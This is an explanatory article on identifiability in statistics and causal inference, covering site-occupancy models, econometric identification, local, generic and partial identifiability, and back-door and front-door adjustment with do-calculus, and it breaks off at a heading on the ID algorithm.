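# Computational identifiability: when a model's parameters or causal effects can be recovered from data

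## What it means for a quantity to be identifiable

In statistics and causal inference, a quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observable data determines its value. Someone who knew that distribution exactly, as if from infinitely many observations, could in principle work out the quantity. If the quantity is not identifiable, two or more values are consistent with the distribution, and no analysis of the same data can determine which is correct. The problem arises when people use observations to learn about something they can't observe directly, such as how many marshes hold toads when toads often escape notice, how strongly buyers respond to a price when sellers respond to it too, or whether an operation causes heart attacks or is just performed more often on older patients.

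Identifiability in this sense assumes perfect knowledge of a distribution and unlimited time to compute with it, but real investigators have finite data and limited computing power. A quantity may be identifiable even if checking this, or computing its value by any known method, would take impractically long. Computational identifiability, broadly understood, concerns the gap between what is identifiable in principle and what can be checked or computed in practice.

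### The definition

A statistical model is a set of candidate probability distributions for the data, together with the assumption that one of them produced the data. A parameter is a number, or a set of numbers, that labels the candidates. For repeated tosses of one coin, the parameter is the chance of heads, θ, and each θ between 0 and 1 gives one candidate. P(θ) denotes the distribution labeled by θ, which gives the probability of each possible observation. The target quantity, or estimand, is what the investigator wants to know, which may be the whole parameter, part of it, or something calculated from it. An estimator is a rule that turns a finite dataset into a guess at the target quantity. For example, the share of heads in a hundred tosses is an estimator of θ.

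A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different data distributions. In mathematical terms, the map from θ to P(θ) is injective, or one-to-one:

if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂), then θ₁ = θ₂.

Two parameter values that give the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and an identifiable model contains no such pair. Often, though, only part of θ matters. If τ(θ) is the target quantity, it is identifiable when all observationally equivalent parameter values agree on it:

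if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂), then τ(θ₁) = τ(θ₂).

This condition holds exactly when τ is a function of the data distribution, so that each distribution in the model corresponds to one value of τ. The definition guarantees that this function exists, but it does not give a formula for the function or limit how long it takes to compute.

Restrictions on the parameter values are part of the model and can determine whether a quantity is identifiable. Suppose that Y = μ + σZ, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. If σ may be negative, it is not identifiable, because the distribution of Z is symmetric about zero and so σ = 2 and σ = −2 give Y the same distribution. If σ must be positive, it is identifiable. As in this example, people usually show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two parameter values that produce the same data distribution but give different values of the quantity.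 To show that a quantity is identifiable, they usually derive a formula for it in terms of the data distribution.

### An animal that observers may miss

When ecologists survey a site and record no animal, the animal may be absent or the observer may have missed it. Suppose the animal occupies each site with probability ψ, a visit to an occupied site detects it with probability p, and nobody ever records it at an empty site. If an observer visits each site once, the record is "seen" with probability ψp and "not seen" with probability 1 − ψp, so the data distribution depends on the two parameters only through their product. The observer would see the animal at 30% of sites on average if ψ = 0.6 and p = 0.5, but also if ψ = 0.5 and p = 0.6. The same is true of every other pair with ψp = 0.3, from ψ = 0.3 and p = 1 to ψ = 1 and p = 0.3. Visiting a thousand more sites once each would give a more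 precise estimate of ψp but still would not determine ψ or p.

Now let the observer visit every site twice. Assume that the animal neither arrives nor leaves between visits, and that at an occupied site the two detections are independent, with the same p. There are four possible records:

| Record at a site | Probability | ψ = 0.6, p = 0.5 | ψ = 0.5, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen on both visits | ψp² | 0.15 | 0.18 |
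| Seen on the first only | ψp(1 − p) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Seen on the second only | ψp(1 − p) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Never seen | 1 − ψ + ψ(1 − p)² | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The distributions now differ, and division recovers the parameters. If the observer sees the animal on a given visit at 30% of sites and on both visits at 15%, then p = ψp²/ψp = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, and ψ = 0.30/0.5 = 0.6. This works only if ψp is above zero. If the animal occupies no sites, the observer can't learn p, the probability of seeing it on a visit to an occupied site.

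MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, applied an occupancy model to records from 32 wetland sites in Maryland. They estimated that American toads occupied 49% of the sites, which was 44% higher than the share where observers had found them. For spring peepers, a noisy frog, the estimate was 85%, only slightly above the observed 83%.

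Identifying occupancy depends heavily on the assumption that p, the chance of detecting birds on a visit to an occupied site, is constant. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary landscapes. In the first, birds occupy 50% of sites and every visit to an occupied site has a 0.8 chance of detecting them. In the second, birds occupy 80% of sites, but p varies between sites with how much of a bird's territory falls within earshot. It averages 0.5 and is mostly near 0 or 1. With two visits per site, the landscapes give nearly the same records. Observers detect birds on any one visit at 40% of sites in both landscapes, and on both visits at 32% of sites in the first and 31% in the second. The standard model, which assumes a single p, estimates occupancy in the second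 landscape at 52% instead of 80%. With ten visits per site, the records differ clearly, but the standard model's estimate is still only 64%.

A small adjustment makes this near match exact. A landscape with ψ = 18/35, or about 0.51, and a constant p of 7/9 has the same two-visit distribution as the landscape with 80% occupancy. Two visits therefore don't identify ψ if the model allows p to vary between sites. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) described a similar problem in estimating the size of an animal population from repeated captures. If the chance of detection may vary freely between individuals, population size is not identifiable, even when no individual's chance is close to zero. Assuming a particular family of distributions for that chance can restore identifiability, but different families can fit the data equally well and imply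 very different population sizes. *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Royle, 2006) showed that the same can happen with site occupancy.

Assumptions can also replace repeat visits. Suppose occupancy and detection each depend on measured features of a site or survey, such as vegetation or weather. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) gives conditions under which one visit is then enough to separate occupancy from detection. At least one of the dependences must have a suitable mathematical form, and the two sets of features must not be identical. The paper also describes estimation from single-visit data as extremely difficult.

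Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on both the model's assumptions and the kind of data collected. One visit identifies the product ψp but not the occupancy ψ itself. Two visits identify ψ if the detection probability p is constant, but not if p may vary. When a kind of data does not identify a quantity, collecting more of it does not help.

Software may not warn users that a parameter is not identifiable. Cole (2017), in the lecture slides *Identifiability*, models a yearly count of adult lapwings, a wading bird. The model's three main parameters are adult survival, juvenile survival and productivity, and the last two appear only as a product. Cole ran a numerical search for the best-fitting values from two starting points. One run returned juvenile survival of 0.51 and productivity of 1.64; the other returned 0.27 and 3.16. Both fitted the data equally well, and both gave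 the same adult survival, 0.58, which the count does identify. An investigator who ran the search only once would have got a productivity estimate that looked definite but depended on the starting point.

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution, which expresses earlier beliefs about the parameters, but they do not remove the difficulty. Cole obtained average productivity estimates of 2.32, 2.78 and 1.63 under three different priors. A prior based on solid outside knowledge can help, but then that knowledge, not the count, separates the two parameters.

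### Origins in econometrics

Economists developed the general theory while trying to recover the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market statistics. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) starts from a market for a single good. In each period the statistician records one price and one quantity, at the point where a demand line and a supply line cross. The slopes of the lines stay fixed while their levels shift at random. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. This false equation has the same form as the true one, a straight-line relation between price and quantity with a random shift, and every observation satisfies it. If the prankster also replaces the supply equation with a mixture and keeps the signs of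 the slopes plausible, the statistician cannot detect the substitution from any number of observations.

Adding a variable, and assuming which equation it belongs in, can distinguish the true demand equation from a mixture of the supply and demand equations. Suppose that the good is a crop, that rainfall affects its supply but not the demand for it, and that rainfall is independent of the random shifts. Any mixture that includes some of the supply equation now contains rainfall, which the model excludes from demand, so the mixture can't be mistaken for the demand equation. The demand equation is therefore identifiable, provided that rainfall does affect supply. The supply equation is still not identifiable, because a mixture of the two equations has the form that the model prescribes for supply.

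In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) defined a "structure" as a specific set of equations together with a specific distribution for the unobserved variables, and a "model" as a set of structures. A parameter is identifiable in a given structure if it has the same value in every observationally equivalent structure in the model. They traced earlier versions of the problem through the economics of Pigou, Schultz and Frisch, factor analysis in psychology, and the "path coefficients" of the geneticist Sewall Wright. They suggested that the general formulation came late because most contributors focused on one field of application.

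Koopmans had already divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to their distribution and involves sampling error. The second goes from that distribution to the equations behind it, which is where the question of identification arises. Koopmans and Reiersol wrote, "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference." They noted that an investigator can nearly always obtain identifiability by adding assumptions, but held that scientific honesty requires those assumptions to rest on prior knowledge of the subject, or perhaps on simplicity, and never on the wish for an answer.

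### Causal models, confounders and interventions

Many of the quantities researchers most want to know describe what would happen if someone changed something. The usual framework for these questions is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and unobserved noise, with a probability distribution over the noise. An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The distribution of Y under do(X=x) can differ from the distribution of Y among cases where X equals x without intervention.

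The most common reason for the difference is a confounder, a variable, often unobserved, that affects two others and makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. The textbook chapter *Identification* uses the example of knee replacements and heart attacks. Older people have more of both, so a dataset without ages would show more heart attacks among people with new knees even if the operation were harmless. No amount of such data would identify the operation's effect.

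Two SCMs can produce the same observational data but imply different causal effects. Let U be the unobserved result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. In model A, X copies U and Y copies X. In model B, X and Y both copy U, so U is a confounder and X has no effect on Y. Both models produce (0, 0) half of the time and (1, 1) the other half, so they are observationally equivalent. Under do(X=1), however, Y is always 1 in model A but is 1 only half of the time in model B. The effect of X on Y is therefore not identifiable from passive observation if the investigator considers both models possible. An experimenter who set X by tossing a separate coin could soon tell them apart, because Y would always match X in model A but only half of the time in model B.

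Even without confounding, an effect can be unidentifiable if some group never receives the treatment. *Identification* gives another example, a tax incentive that the law grants only to people who earn less than $50,000. The records contain nobody who earned more and received it, so its effect on higher earners cannot be identified from them without further assumptions.

The same formal definition applies to causal quantities, with SCMs in place of parameter values. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable within a class of SCMs if any two members that give the observed variables the same distribution also give the quantity the same value. The paper calls this "theoretical identifiability" because the definition assumes the distribution is known and leaves out the work of getting an answer from data.

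### Feasible and infeasible computation

Computer scientists usually formalize "feasible" as "runs in polynomial time". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential running times, such as 2ⁿ, grow much faster. For an input of size 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, while 2ⁿ steps would take it roughly 40 trillion years. The definition is imperfect, because an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps is polynomial and still useless. However, polynomial-time algorithms for natural problems tend to be practical or to become so.

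Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Given a coloured map, anyone can quickly verify that it uses three colours and that no two neighbouring regions share one, but finding such a colouring, or establishing that none exists, can be far harder. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although this is unproved. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as inputs grow, so particular instances, even large ones, may still be easy.

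### Three separate questions

With these terms in hand, one can take apart three questions that discussions of identifiability tend to run together:

1. Is the quantity identifiable?
2. Can a feasible computation decide whether it is, given a description of the model?
3. Can one compute its value from a feasible amount of data in feasible time?

For the animal survey with two visits and constant p, all three answers are yes: the quantity is identifiable, a line of algebra proves it, and a division gives its value. With only one visit to each site, the quantity is not identifiable, because the product of two real numbers does not determine the numbers. A quantity can also be identifiable but hard to compute. The product of two primes determines the primes, apart from their order, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for recovering them on an ordinary computer. Limited data can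 be an obstacle too. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) cautions that a model may be identifiable in structure while the dataset is too poor to estimate its parameters.

People use "computational identifiability" loosely for all of these matters, but Bynum and colleagues also define it formally. Under their definition, a quantity is identifiable if some estimator in a chosen class comes within a specified error of it with a specified probability, given a stated prior over causal models.

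## Partial and approximate forms of identifiability

By definition, a parameter is either identifiable or not, which is too coarse a distinction for many problems. The survey with one visit per site does not identify occupancy, but it still rules out many values. If observers see the animal at 30% of sites on average, it can't be living at only 10% of them. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts well over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone, many of them for intermediate cases like this one. Some of these terms describe weaker results that people prove because full identifiability is too hard to establish, and others describe what we can still learn from the data when full identifiability fails.

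### Global and local identifiability

Suppose a measurement Y equals θ² plus standard normal noise. The distribution of Y determines θ² but not the sign of θ. If θ² is 9, then θ could be 3 or −3, and no amount of data can determine which. But if we also knew that θ was close to 3, we could conclude that it was exactly 3, because no other nearby value gives the same distribution.

A parameter is locally identifiable at a value θ₀ if some neighbourhood of θ₀ contains no other value observationally equivalent to θ₀. The ordinary definition compares θ₀ with every value the model allows, and writers call it global identifiability when they need to distinguish it from the local version. Global identifiability implies local identifiability, but the converse is false, as the example of θ² shows.

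Lewbel gives an example in which all we can learn from the data about a parameter θ is that m(θ) = 0, for some known function m. If m is strictly increasing, the equation has at most one solution, so θ is globally identifiable. If m is a polynomial of degree J, the equation has at most J solutions, all isolated, so θ is locally identifiable. If m is merely continuous, it may equal zero on a whole interval, in which case θ is not even locally identifiable.

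When only a few isolated candidates remain, a little outside knowledge can be enough to pick the right one. Lewbel mentions an economic model in which a coefficient has two possible values, one positive and one negative, so a theory that predicts the sign identifies the coefficient. Knowing the sign or rough size of ψ would not identify it in the one-visit survey, because the pairs with ψp = 0.3 form a continuous curve, and every pair on it has observationally equivalent pairs arbitrarily close to it.

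### Rothenberg's rank condition

Local identifiability has a test that needs only derivatives. Write f(y; θ) for the probability, or probability density, of an observation y when the parameters are θ = (θ₁, …, θₖ). The information matrix has k rows and k columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the expected value of

(∂ log f / ∂θᵢ) × (∂ log f / ∂θⱼ).

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to small changes in the model's k parameters. It is singular, meaning its rank is below k, if the parameters can move in some direction without changing those probabilities to first order. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under weak regularity conditions a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular.

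The theorem, as stated in *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017), requires the rank of the information matrix to be constant in a neighbourhood of the point. In the θ² model the information is 4θ², which is zero at θ = 0. Yet θ = 0 is identifiable, even globally, because no other number squares to zero. The theorem does not cover this point because the rank drops only there. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) says that small changes along a direction of zero information are indistinguishable "to second order". They may still be detectable at a higher order, as they are here. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of power systems, treats any rank-deficient information matrix as a sign of local unidentifiability. This is a good working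 rule, but it fails at isolated points like θ = 0.

A second version of the test is often easier to apply. It takes the derivative of each number that determines the data distribution with respect to each parameter. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, and the test checks whether its rank equals the number of parameters. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, describe a full-rank derivative matrix as the classical sufficient condition for local identification, and derive an analogous result for models whose unknowns include functions.

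In the one-visit survey, the distribution depends only on the product ψp. The derivative of ψp is p with respect to ψ and ψ with respect to p, so the Jacobian is the single row (p, ψ). Its rank is 1, which is less than the number of parameters, 2. Raising ψ by a tiny percentage and lowering p by the same percentage moves the parameters in the direction that leaves the distribution unchanged to first order.

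With two visits, the probabilities of all four records follow from two numbers, the chance ψp of a sighting on a given visit and the chance ψp² of a sighting on both.

| Number that the data determine | Derivative with respect to ψ | Derivative with respect to p |
|---|---|---|
| ψp | p | ψ |
| ψp² | p² | 2ψp |

The determinant is p × 2ψp − ψ × p² = ψp². For ψ = 0.6 and p = 0.5, it equals 0.15. It is positive when ψ and p are both positive, so the rank is 2 and the parameters are locally identifiable.

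Passing the test does not establish global identifiability. In the θ² model, the information at θ = 3 is 36, which is nonzero, but θ = −3 fits equally well. For the two-visit survey, global identifiability follows from the division that recovers p and then ψ. There are fewer general results for global identifiability than for local identifiability. The reading notes *Rothenberg (1971)* list two from Rothenberg's article. The first covers exponential families, such as the normal and Poisson distributions, when they are written in a standard form and the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set containing all allowed parameter values. The second covers models in which each parameter is the expected value of a known function of the data.

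### Generic identifiability

The determinant ψp² is zero when ψ or p is zero, and identifiability fails there. For example, an animal that lives at every site but is never detected produces the same blank records as an animal that lives at none. These exceptions lie along two edges of the square of all possible pairs (ψ, p), so they have zero area.

A parameter is generically identifiable if the values at which identifiability fails form a set of measure zero. These values are usually the solutions of a polynomial equation, here ψp = 0. Lewbel suggests imagining that the true value is drawn at random, with every allowed value equally likely. Generic identifiability then means that the probability of drawing a value that the data distribution does not determine is zero.

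Local identifiability requires the true value to be distinguishable only from nearby values, while generic identifiability requires it to be distinguishable from all other values but allows exceptions for some true values. Neither implies the other. In the θ² model, θ is locally identifiable everywhere but not generically identifiable, because every nonzero θ has an equivalent value, −θ. The two-visit survey is generically identifiable, but it is not locally identifiable on the two edges of the square.

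An exception can be negligible in this mathematical sense and still be common in practice. For example, an investigator may want the slope β that relates Y to a variable that can be recorded only with error. Lewbel cites Reiersøl's 1950 proof that, if the variable, the measurement error and the remaining error in Y are mutually independent, β is identifiable unless the recorded data are jointly normal. The normal is a tiny exception among all possible distributions, but it is the one researchers most often assume.

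### Identifiability up to a symmetry

Suppose a pond contains fish of two ages and a biologist measures their lengths without knowing their ages. Lengths are normally distributed around 10 cm in one age group, which contains 30% of the fish, and around 16 cm in the other, which contains 70%. The overall distribution of lengths is a mixture of the two. It determines both averages and both shares, but not which group is "group 1", because exchanging the labels changes the parameter values but not the data distribution. With K distinct groups there are K! ways to label them, which is more than 3.6 million for ten groups.

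The parameters of such a model are identifiable up to a symmetry, meaning that the data distribution determines them except for a known set of changes that do not affect it. This ambiguity is harmless if none of those changes alters the target quantity. The share of fish in the group with the smaller average length is identifiable because it is 30% under either labelling, but the average length of "group 1" is not, because it depends on the labelling. A Bayesian simulation that switches between the labellings and spends equal time in each would give an average length of 13 cm for both groups, although neither group has that average.

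In other problems the labels are what the investigator wants to know. Suppose a laboratory applies three imperfect tests for an infection to each person, and nobody can check the true status. Assume that 30% of people have the infection, that each test is positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people, and that the three results are independent given a person's status. A population in which 70% have the infection, and each test is positive for 20% of the infected and 90% of the uninfected, would give the same pattern of results. The two cases differ only in which group is labeled infected, so the results cannot show whether the infection rate is 30% or 70%. Assuming that each test is positive more often in infected people removes the ambiguity. This assumption is easy to defend, but it cannot be derived from the test results.

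Changes of scale raise the same issue. In one of Lewbel's examples, the average of Y is an unknown increasing function g of a weighted sum of measured features. Doubling all the weights and adjusting g to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. Economists therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the first weight to 1. Lewbel calls this a free normalization if the investigator wants only predictions, or the effect of a feature on the average of Y. But if the weighted sum is the number of dollars people would pay for a product, an arbitrary scale gives a wrong answer. The correct scale then comes from the prices at which people accept or refuse the product.

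A convention that is harmless in one model can also restrict another. Models of choice often assign zero utility to the option of choosing none of the products. This only sets a reference point when the model covers a single choice, but in a model of choices over time it assumes that the option has the same utility in every period, which is a substantive assumption about preferences.

Rothenberg's condition detects symmetries under changes of scale but can miss symmetries under relabelling or changes of sign. A change of scale can be arbitrarily small, which makes the information matrix singular. A relabelling or a change of sign usually leads to a distant parameter value, so the matrix can still be nonsingular. Neural network weights have both kinds of symmetry.

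### Set identification

A quantity is set-identified, or partially identified, if the data distribution and the assumptions confine it to a set that contains more than one value but is smaller than the full range of possible values. In the one-visit survey, for example, ψp = 0.3 means that ψ could be anything from 0.3 to 1. Unlike a confidence interval, this set does not shrink to a point as the sample grows. A further assumption can narrow it. If trials elsewhere justify assuming that p is at least 0.5, ψ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

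*Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) traces the approach to Frisch, who in 1934 studied the slope between two variables that are both measured with error. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values, and the recorded variables X and Y have a positive covariance, the slope lies between cov(X, Y)/var(X) and var(Y)/cov(X, Y). For example, if the covariance is 1, var(X) is 2 and var(Y) is 1.5, the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5. The bounds also hold for normal data, where Reiersøl's result does not yield a single value.

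The economist Charles Manski has made the main case for reporting such sets. Suppose that 80% of people answer a survey question and half of them answer yes. Without any information about the other 20%, we can conclude only that between 40% and 60% of the whole population would answer yes. Researchers commonly report 50%, assuming that whether people answer is unrelated to what they would say. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers such assumptions rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. He appeals to what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which states that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. People who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on conclusions drawn from weaker ones, and adding assumptions one at a time shows how much each one contributes to the answer.

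Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, also recommend starting from plausible assumptions and asking what they imply, instead of choosing assumptions because they yield a single value. They distinguish the sharp identified set, which contains only values compatible with the data distribution and the assumptions, from an outer set, which contains the true value but may also include values that a fuller analysis would exclude. An investigator who can't work out all of a model's implications can still report a valid outer set.

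Critics reply that the sets are often too wide to act on. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and that by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting error values too large to be useful. In a job-training example in the tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification*, the assumption-free bounds on the causal effect run from −0.298 to 0.702, which leaves even the direction of the effect undetermined. Sometimes there are no bounds at all. Lewbel points out that if just 1% of values fall above the range that a measuring instrument can record, the average could be arbitrarily large.

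Manski answers that a decision can be made without identifying a single value. One rule he recommends is minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an action is how far its result falls short of the best available result. Suppose protecting a group of wetlands costs 4 units and yields a benefit of 10ψ, where ψ lies between 0.3 and 1. The net gain could be anything from −1 to 6, so we cannot tell from the set whether protection is worthwhile. The largest possible regret is 1 if the wetlands are protected and 6 if they are not, so the rule favours protection. If the cost were only 2 units, protection would be worthwhile at every value in the set, and no such rule would be needed.

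Whether a set is too wide therefore depends on the decision. But minimax regret gives great weight to the ends of the set, which may be the least believable values. In this example, the regret of 6 arises only if the animal lives at every site and observers miss it on 70% of visits. An ecologist who finds that absurd has a reason to assume a higher p. Stating that assumption and recomputing the set seems better than silently ignoring the extreme case or letting it determine the choice.

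### Structural and practical identifiability

People who model dynamical systems, such as the course of a drug through the body or the growth of a population, distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements of the system's output over time would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the available data, with their noise and gaps, determine it precisely enough to be useful.

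Suppose the liver breaks down a drug at rate k₁ and the kidneys remove it unchanged at rate k₂. The amount in the blood then falls exponentially at rate k₁ + k₂. Even a perfect, continuous record of the blood level determines only this sum, so k₁ and k₂ are structurally unidentifiable from blood data alone. Also measuring the drug excreted in urine identifies both rates, because the share of the dose that eventually appears there is k₂/(k₁ + k₂).

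If no urine samples are available, an investigator can either report the sum alone or bound each rate. If the sum is 0.5 per hour, each rate lies between 0 and 0.5. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) contrasts the first approach, which redefines the parameters so that some are fully identifiable, with the second, which keeps the original parameters and bounds them, as Manski does. It describes bounds as the natural choice when the original parameters are of interest, as policy effects are.

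A parameter can be structurally identifiable but practically unidentifiable. Suppose a bacterial population starts at 10 cells and grows at a rate of 1 per hour, slowing as it approaches K, the maximum the food supply can support. Under the standard logistic growth equation, the population after three hours is about 197 if K is 10,000 and about 199 if K is 20,000. Perfect measurements would distinguish the two, so K is structurally identifiable, but counts with a 5% error would not. After ten hours the populations would be about 9,600 and 18,300, and even rough counts would distinguish them.

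The information matrix can help detect both kinds of failure. Outside exceptional points, an eigenvalue of exactly zero means that a combination of parameters is structurally unidentifiable. As *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* explains, small eigenvalues correspond to combinations that have little effect on the model's output. No fixed threshold separates small from large, because the cutoff depends on the noise and the number of measurements. Better or longer measurements of the same output can fix a practical failure, as with the bacteria, but not a structural one.

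## Identifying causal effects from a causal graph

Researchers rarely know the equations of the structural causal model behind their data, but they may know which variables could directly affect which others. A causal graph records this knowledge. It has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it may directly affect. These arrows form no directed cycles. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that may share an unobserved cause. Because the effect an arrow represents may be zero, the assumptions are in the arrows the graph leaves out.

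### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl applied the general definition of identifiability to the class of SCMs that fit a given graph. Let V stand for all the observed variables. The effect of X on Y is identifiable from the graph if, for any two SCMs in this class,

if P₁(V) = P₂(V), then P₁(Y | do(X=x)) = P₂(Y | do(X=x)) for every x.

The equations may have any form and the noise any distribution.

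The smallest graph on which identification fails, known as the bow graph, has an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed arrow between them. Both of the earlier coin models fit it. In model A, Y copies X, while in model B, X and Y both copy a hidden coin. Noise does not help to tell them apart. If Y's value flips with probability 10% in each model, both produce (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 0.45 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 0.05 each. But P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B.

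*Beyond the back-door* (Plečko, Bradač and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with normally distributed variables, where the same data are consistent both with X having no effect on Y and with a one-unit increase in X raising Y by one unit. If an investigator can justify deleting the two-headed arrow, model B no longer fits the graph, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), which is 0.9 in the coin example.

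### Back-door adjustment

A back-door path is a path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Such a path can make X and Y correlate even if X has no effect on Y. The usual remedy is to compare cases that have the same values of some set of observed variables Z. This works if Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that Z block every back-door path and contain no descendants of X (variables that X affects directly or indirectly).

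Blocking depends on how the arrows meet. A variable on a path is a collider if two arrowheads point at it, as in X → C ← Y. Putting a non-collider in Z blocks the path. A collider blocks the path by itself, as long as neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z meets the criterion, the effect is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z.

In the example of knee replacements and heart attacks, suppose that ages are now recorded, and that half of the people are old and half are young. Surgeons operate on 30% of the old and 10% of the young, and 10% of the old and 2% of the young have heart attacks whether or not they have the operation. The heart attack rate is 8% among people with new knees and 5.5% among the rest, because three quarters of the people with new knees are old. The formula instead weights the two age groups by their shares of the whole population.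 This gives a rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% both with and without the operation, so the effect is zero.

Adjusting for an additional variable can introduce bias. Suppose X and Y record two separate coin tosses, and Z records whether at least one coin landed heads. X and Y are unrelated overall, but they are related among the cases where Z is "yes", because if one coin landed tails, the other must have landed heads. Adjusting for a variable that precedes X in time can have the same effect if that variable shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y.

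Checking one set is enough to tell whether any set meets the criterion. That set contains all the ancestors of X and Y, except X, Y and the variables on directed paths from X to Y. (The ancestors of a variable are those that affect it directly or through others.) If any set meets the criterion, this one does, so there is no need to search all 2ⁿ possible sets of the n candidate variables.

### Front-door adjustment

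Some effects are identifiable even when no set of observed variables meets the back-door criterion. Suppose a training course (X) helps people find work (Y) only through the certificate it gives them (M), and unrecorded motivation affects both who takes the course and who finds work. The graph is X → M → Y, with a two-headed arrow between X and Y to represent motivation. No observed variable can block this back-door path.

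Both steps of the causal chain are nonetheless identifiable. Nothing confounds X and M, so the effect of the course on certificates is P(m | x). The only back-door path from M to Y runs through X, so adjusting for X identifies the effect of certificates on work. Combining them gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

x′ takes both values of X, regardless of which value the intervention sets. Suppose half of the people take the course, and 90% of those who take it hold the certificate, compared with 10% of those who don't. The share who find work is as follows.

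| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the certificate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No certificate | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Averaged over the two columns, the probability that a certificate leads to work is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the probability that having no certificate does so is 0.3. If everyone took the course, the share finding work would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. The effect of the course is therefore 0.32. The raw difference between those who took it and those who didn't is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, so 0.20 of that difference comes from motivation.

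The weak point is the assumption that motivation does not affect who earns the certificate. Plečko and colleagues recount a long dispute over whether such assumptions are ever believable. The statistician David Cox and a co-author called the front-door graph unrealistic in 1995 for this reason, and the economist Guido Imbens questioned its use for smoking and lung cancer in 2020. Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, by contrast, suggested in 2018 that the method could rival randomized trials because it handles confounders that nobody has measured or thought of. Few applied studies have used it so far. In the training example the critics seem to be right, since motivated people probably study harder for the certificate.

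### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. The rules cover back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and many other cases. In them, x, w and z are the values of three sets of variables: X is already under intervention, W is already observed, and Z is the set that the rule changes. "Separates" means X and W together block every path between Y and Z.

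- **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
- **Exchanging an intervention for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- **Dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into those variables in Z that are not ancestors of W once the arrows into X are gone.

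A two-headed arrow counts as an arrow into both of its ends. The aim is to reach an expression without do( ), since the data distribution determines any such expression.

The front-door formula follows in a few lines. Probability theory alone gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).

Replacing the intervention on X with an observation turns P(m | do(x)) into P(m | x). The same rule in reverse turns P(y | do(x), m) into P(y | do(x), do(m)), and removing the intervention on X gives P(y | do(m)). Splitting this by the values of X gives the sum over x′ of P(y | do(m), x′) P(x′ | do(m)). Replacing the intervention on M with an observation in the first factor and removing it from the second gives the sum over x′ of P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

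However, the rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, so someone who fails to identify an effect can't tell whether it is unidentifiable or whether another attempt would have worked.

### The ID algorithm

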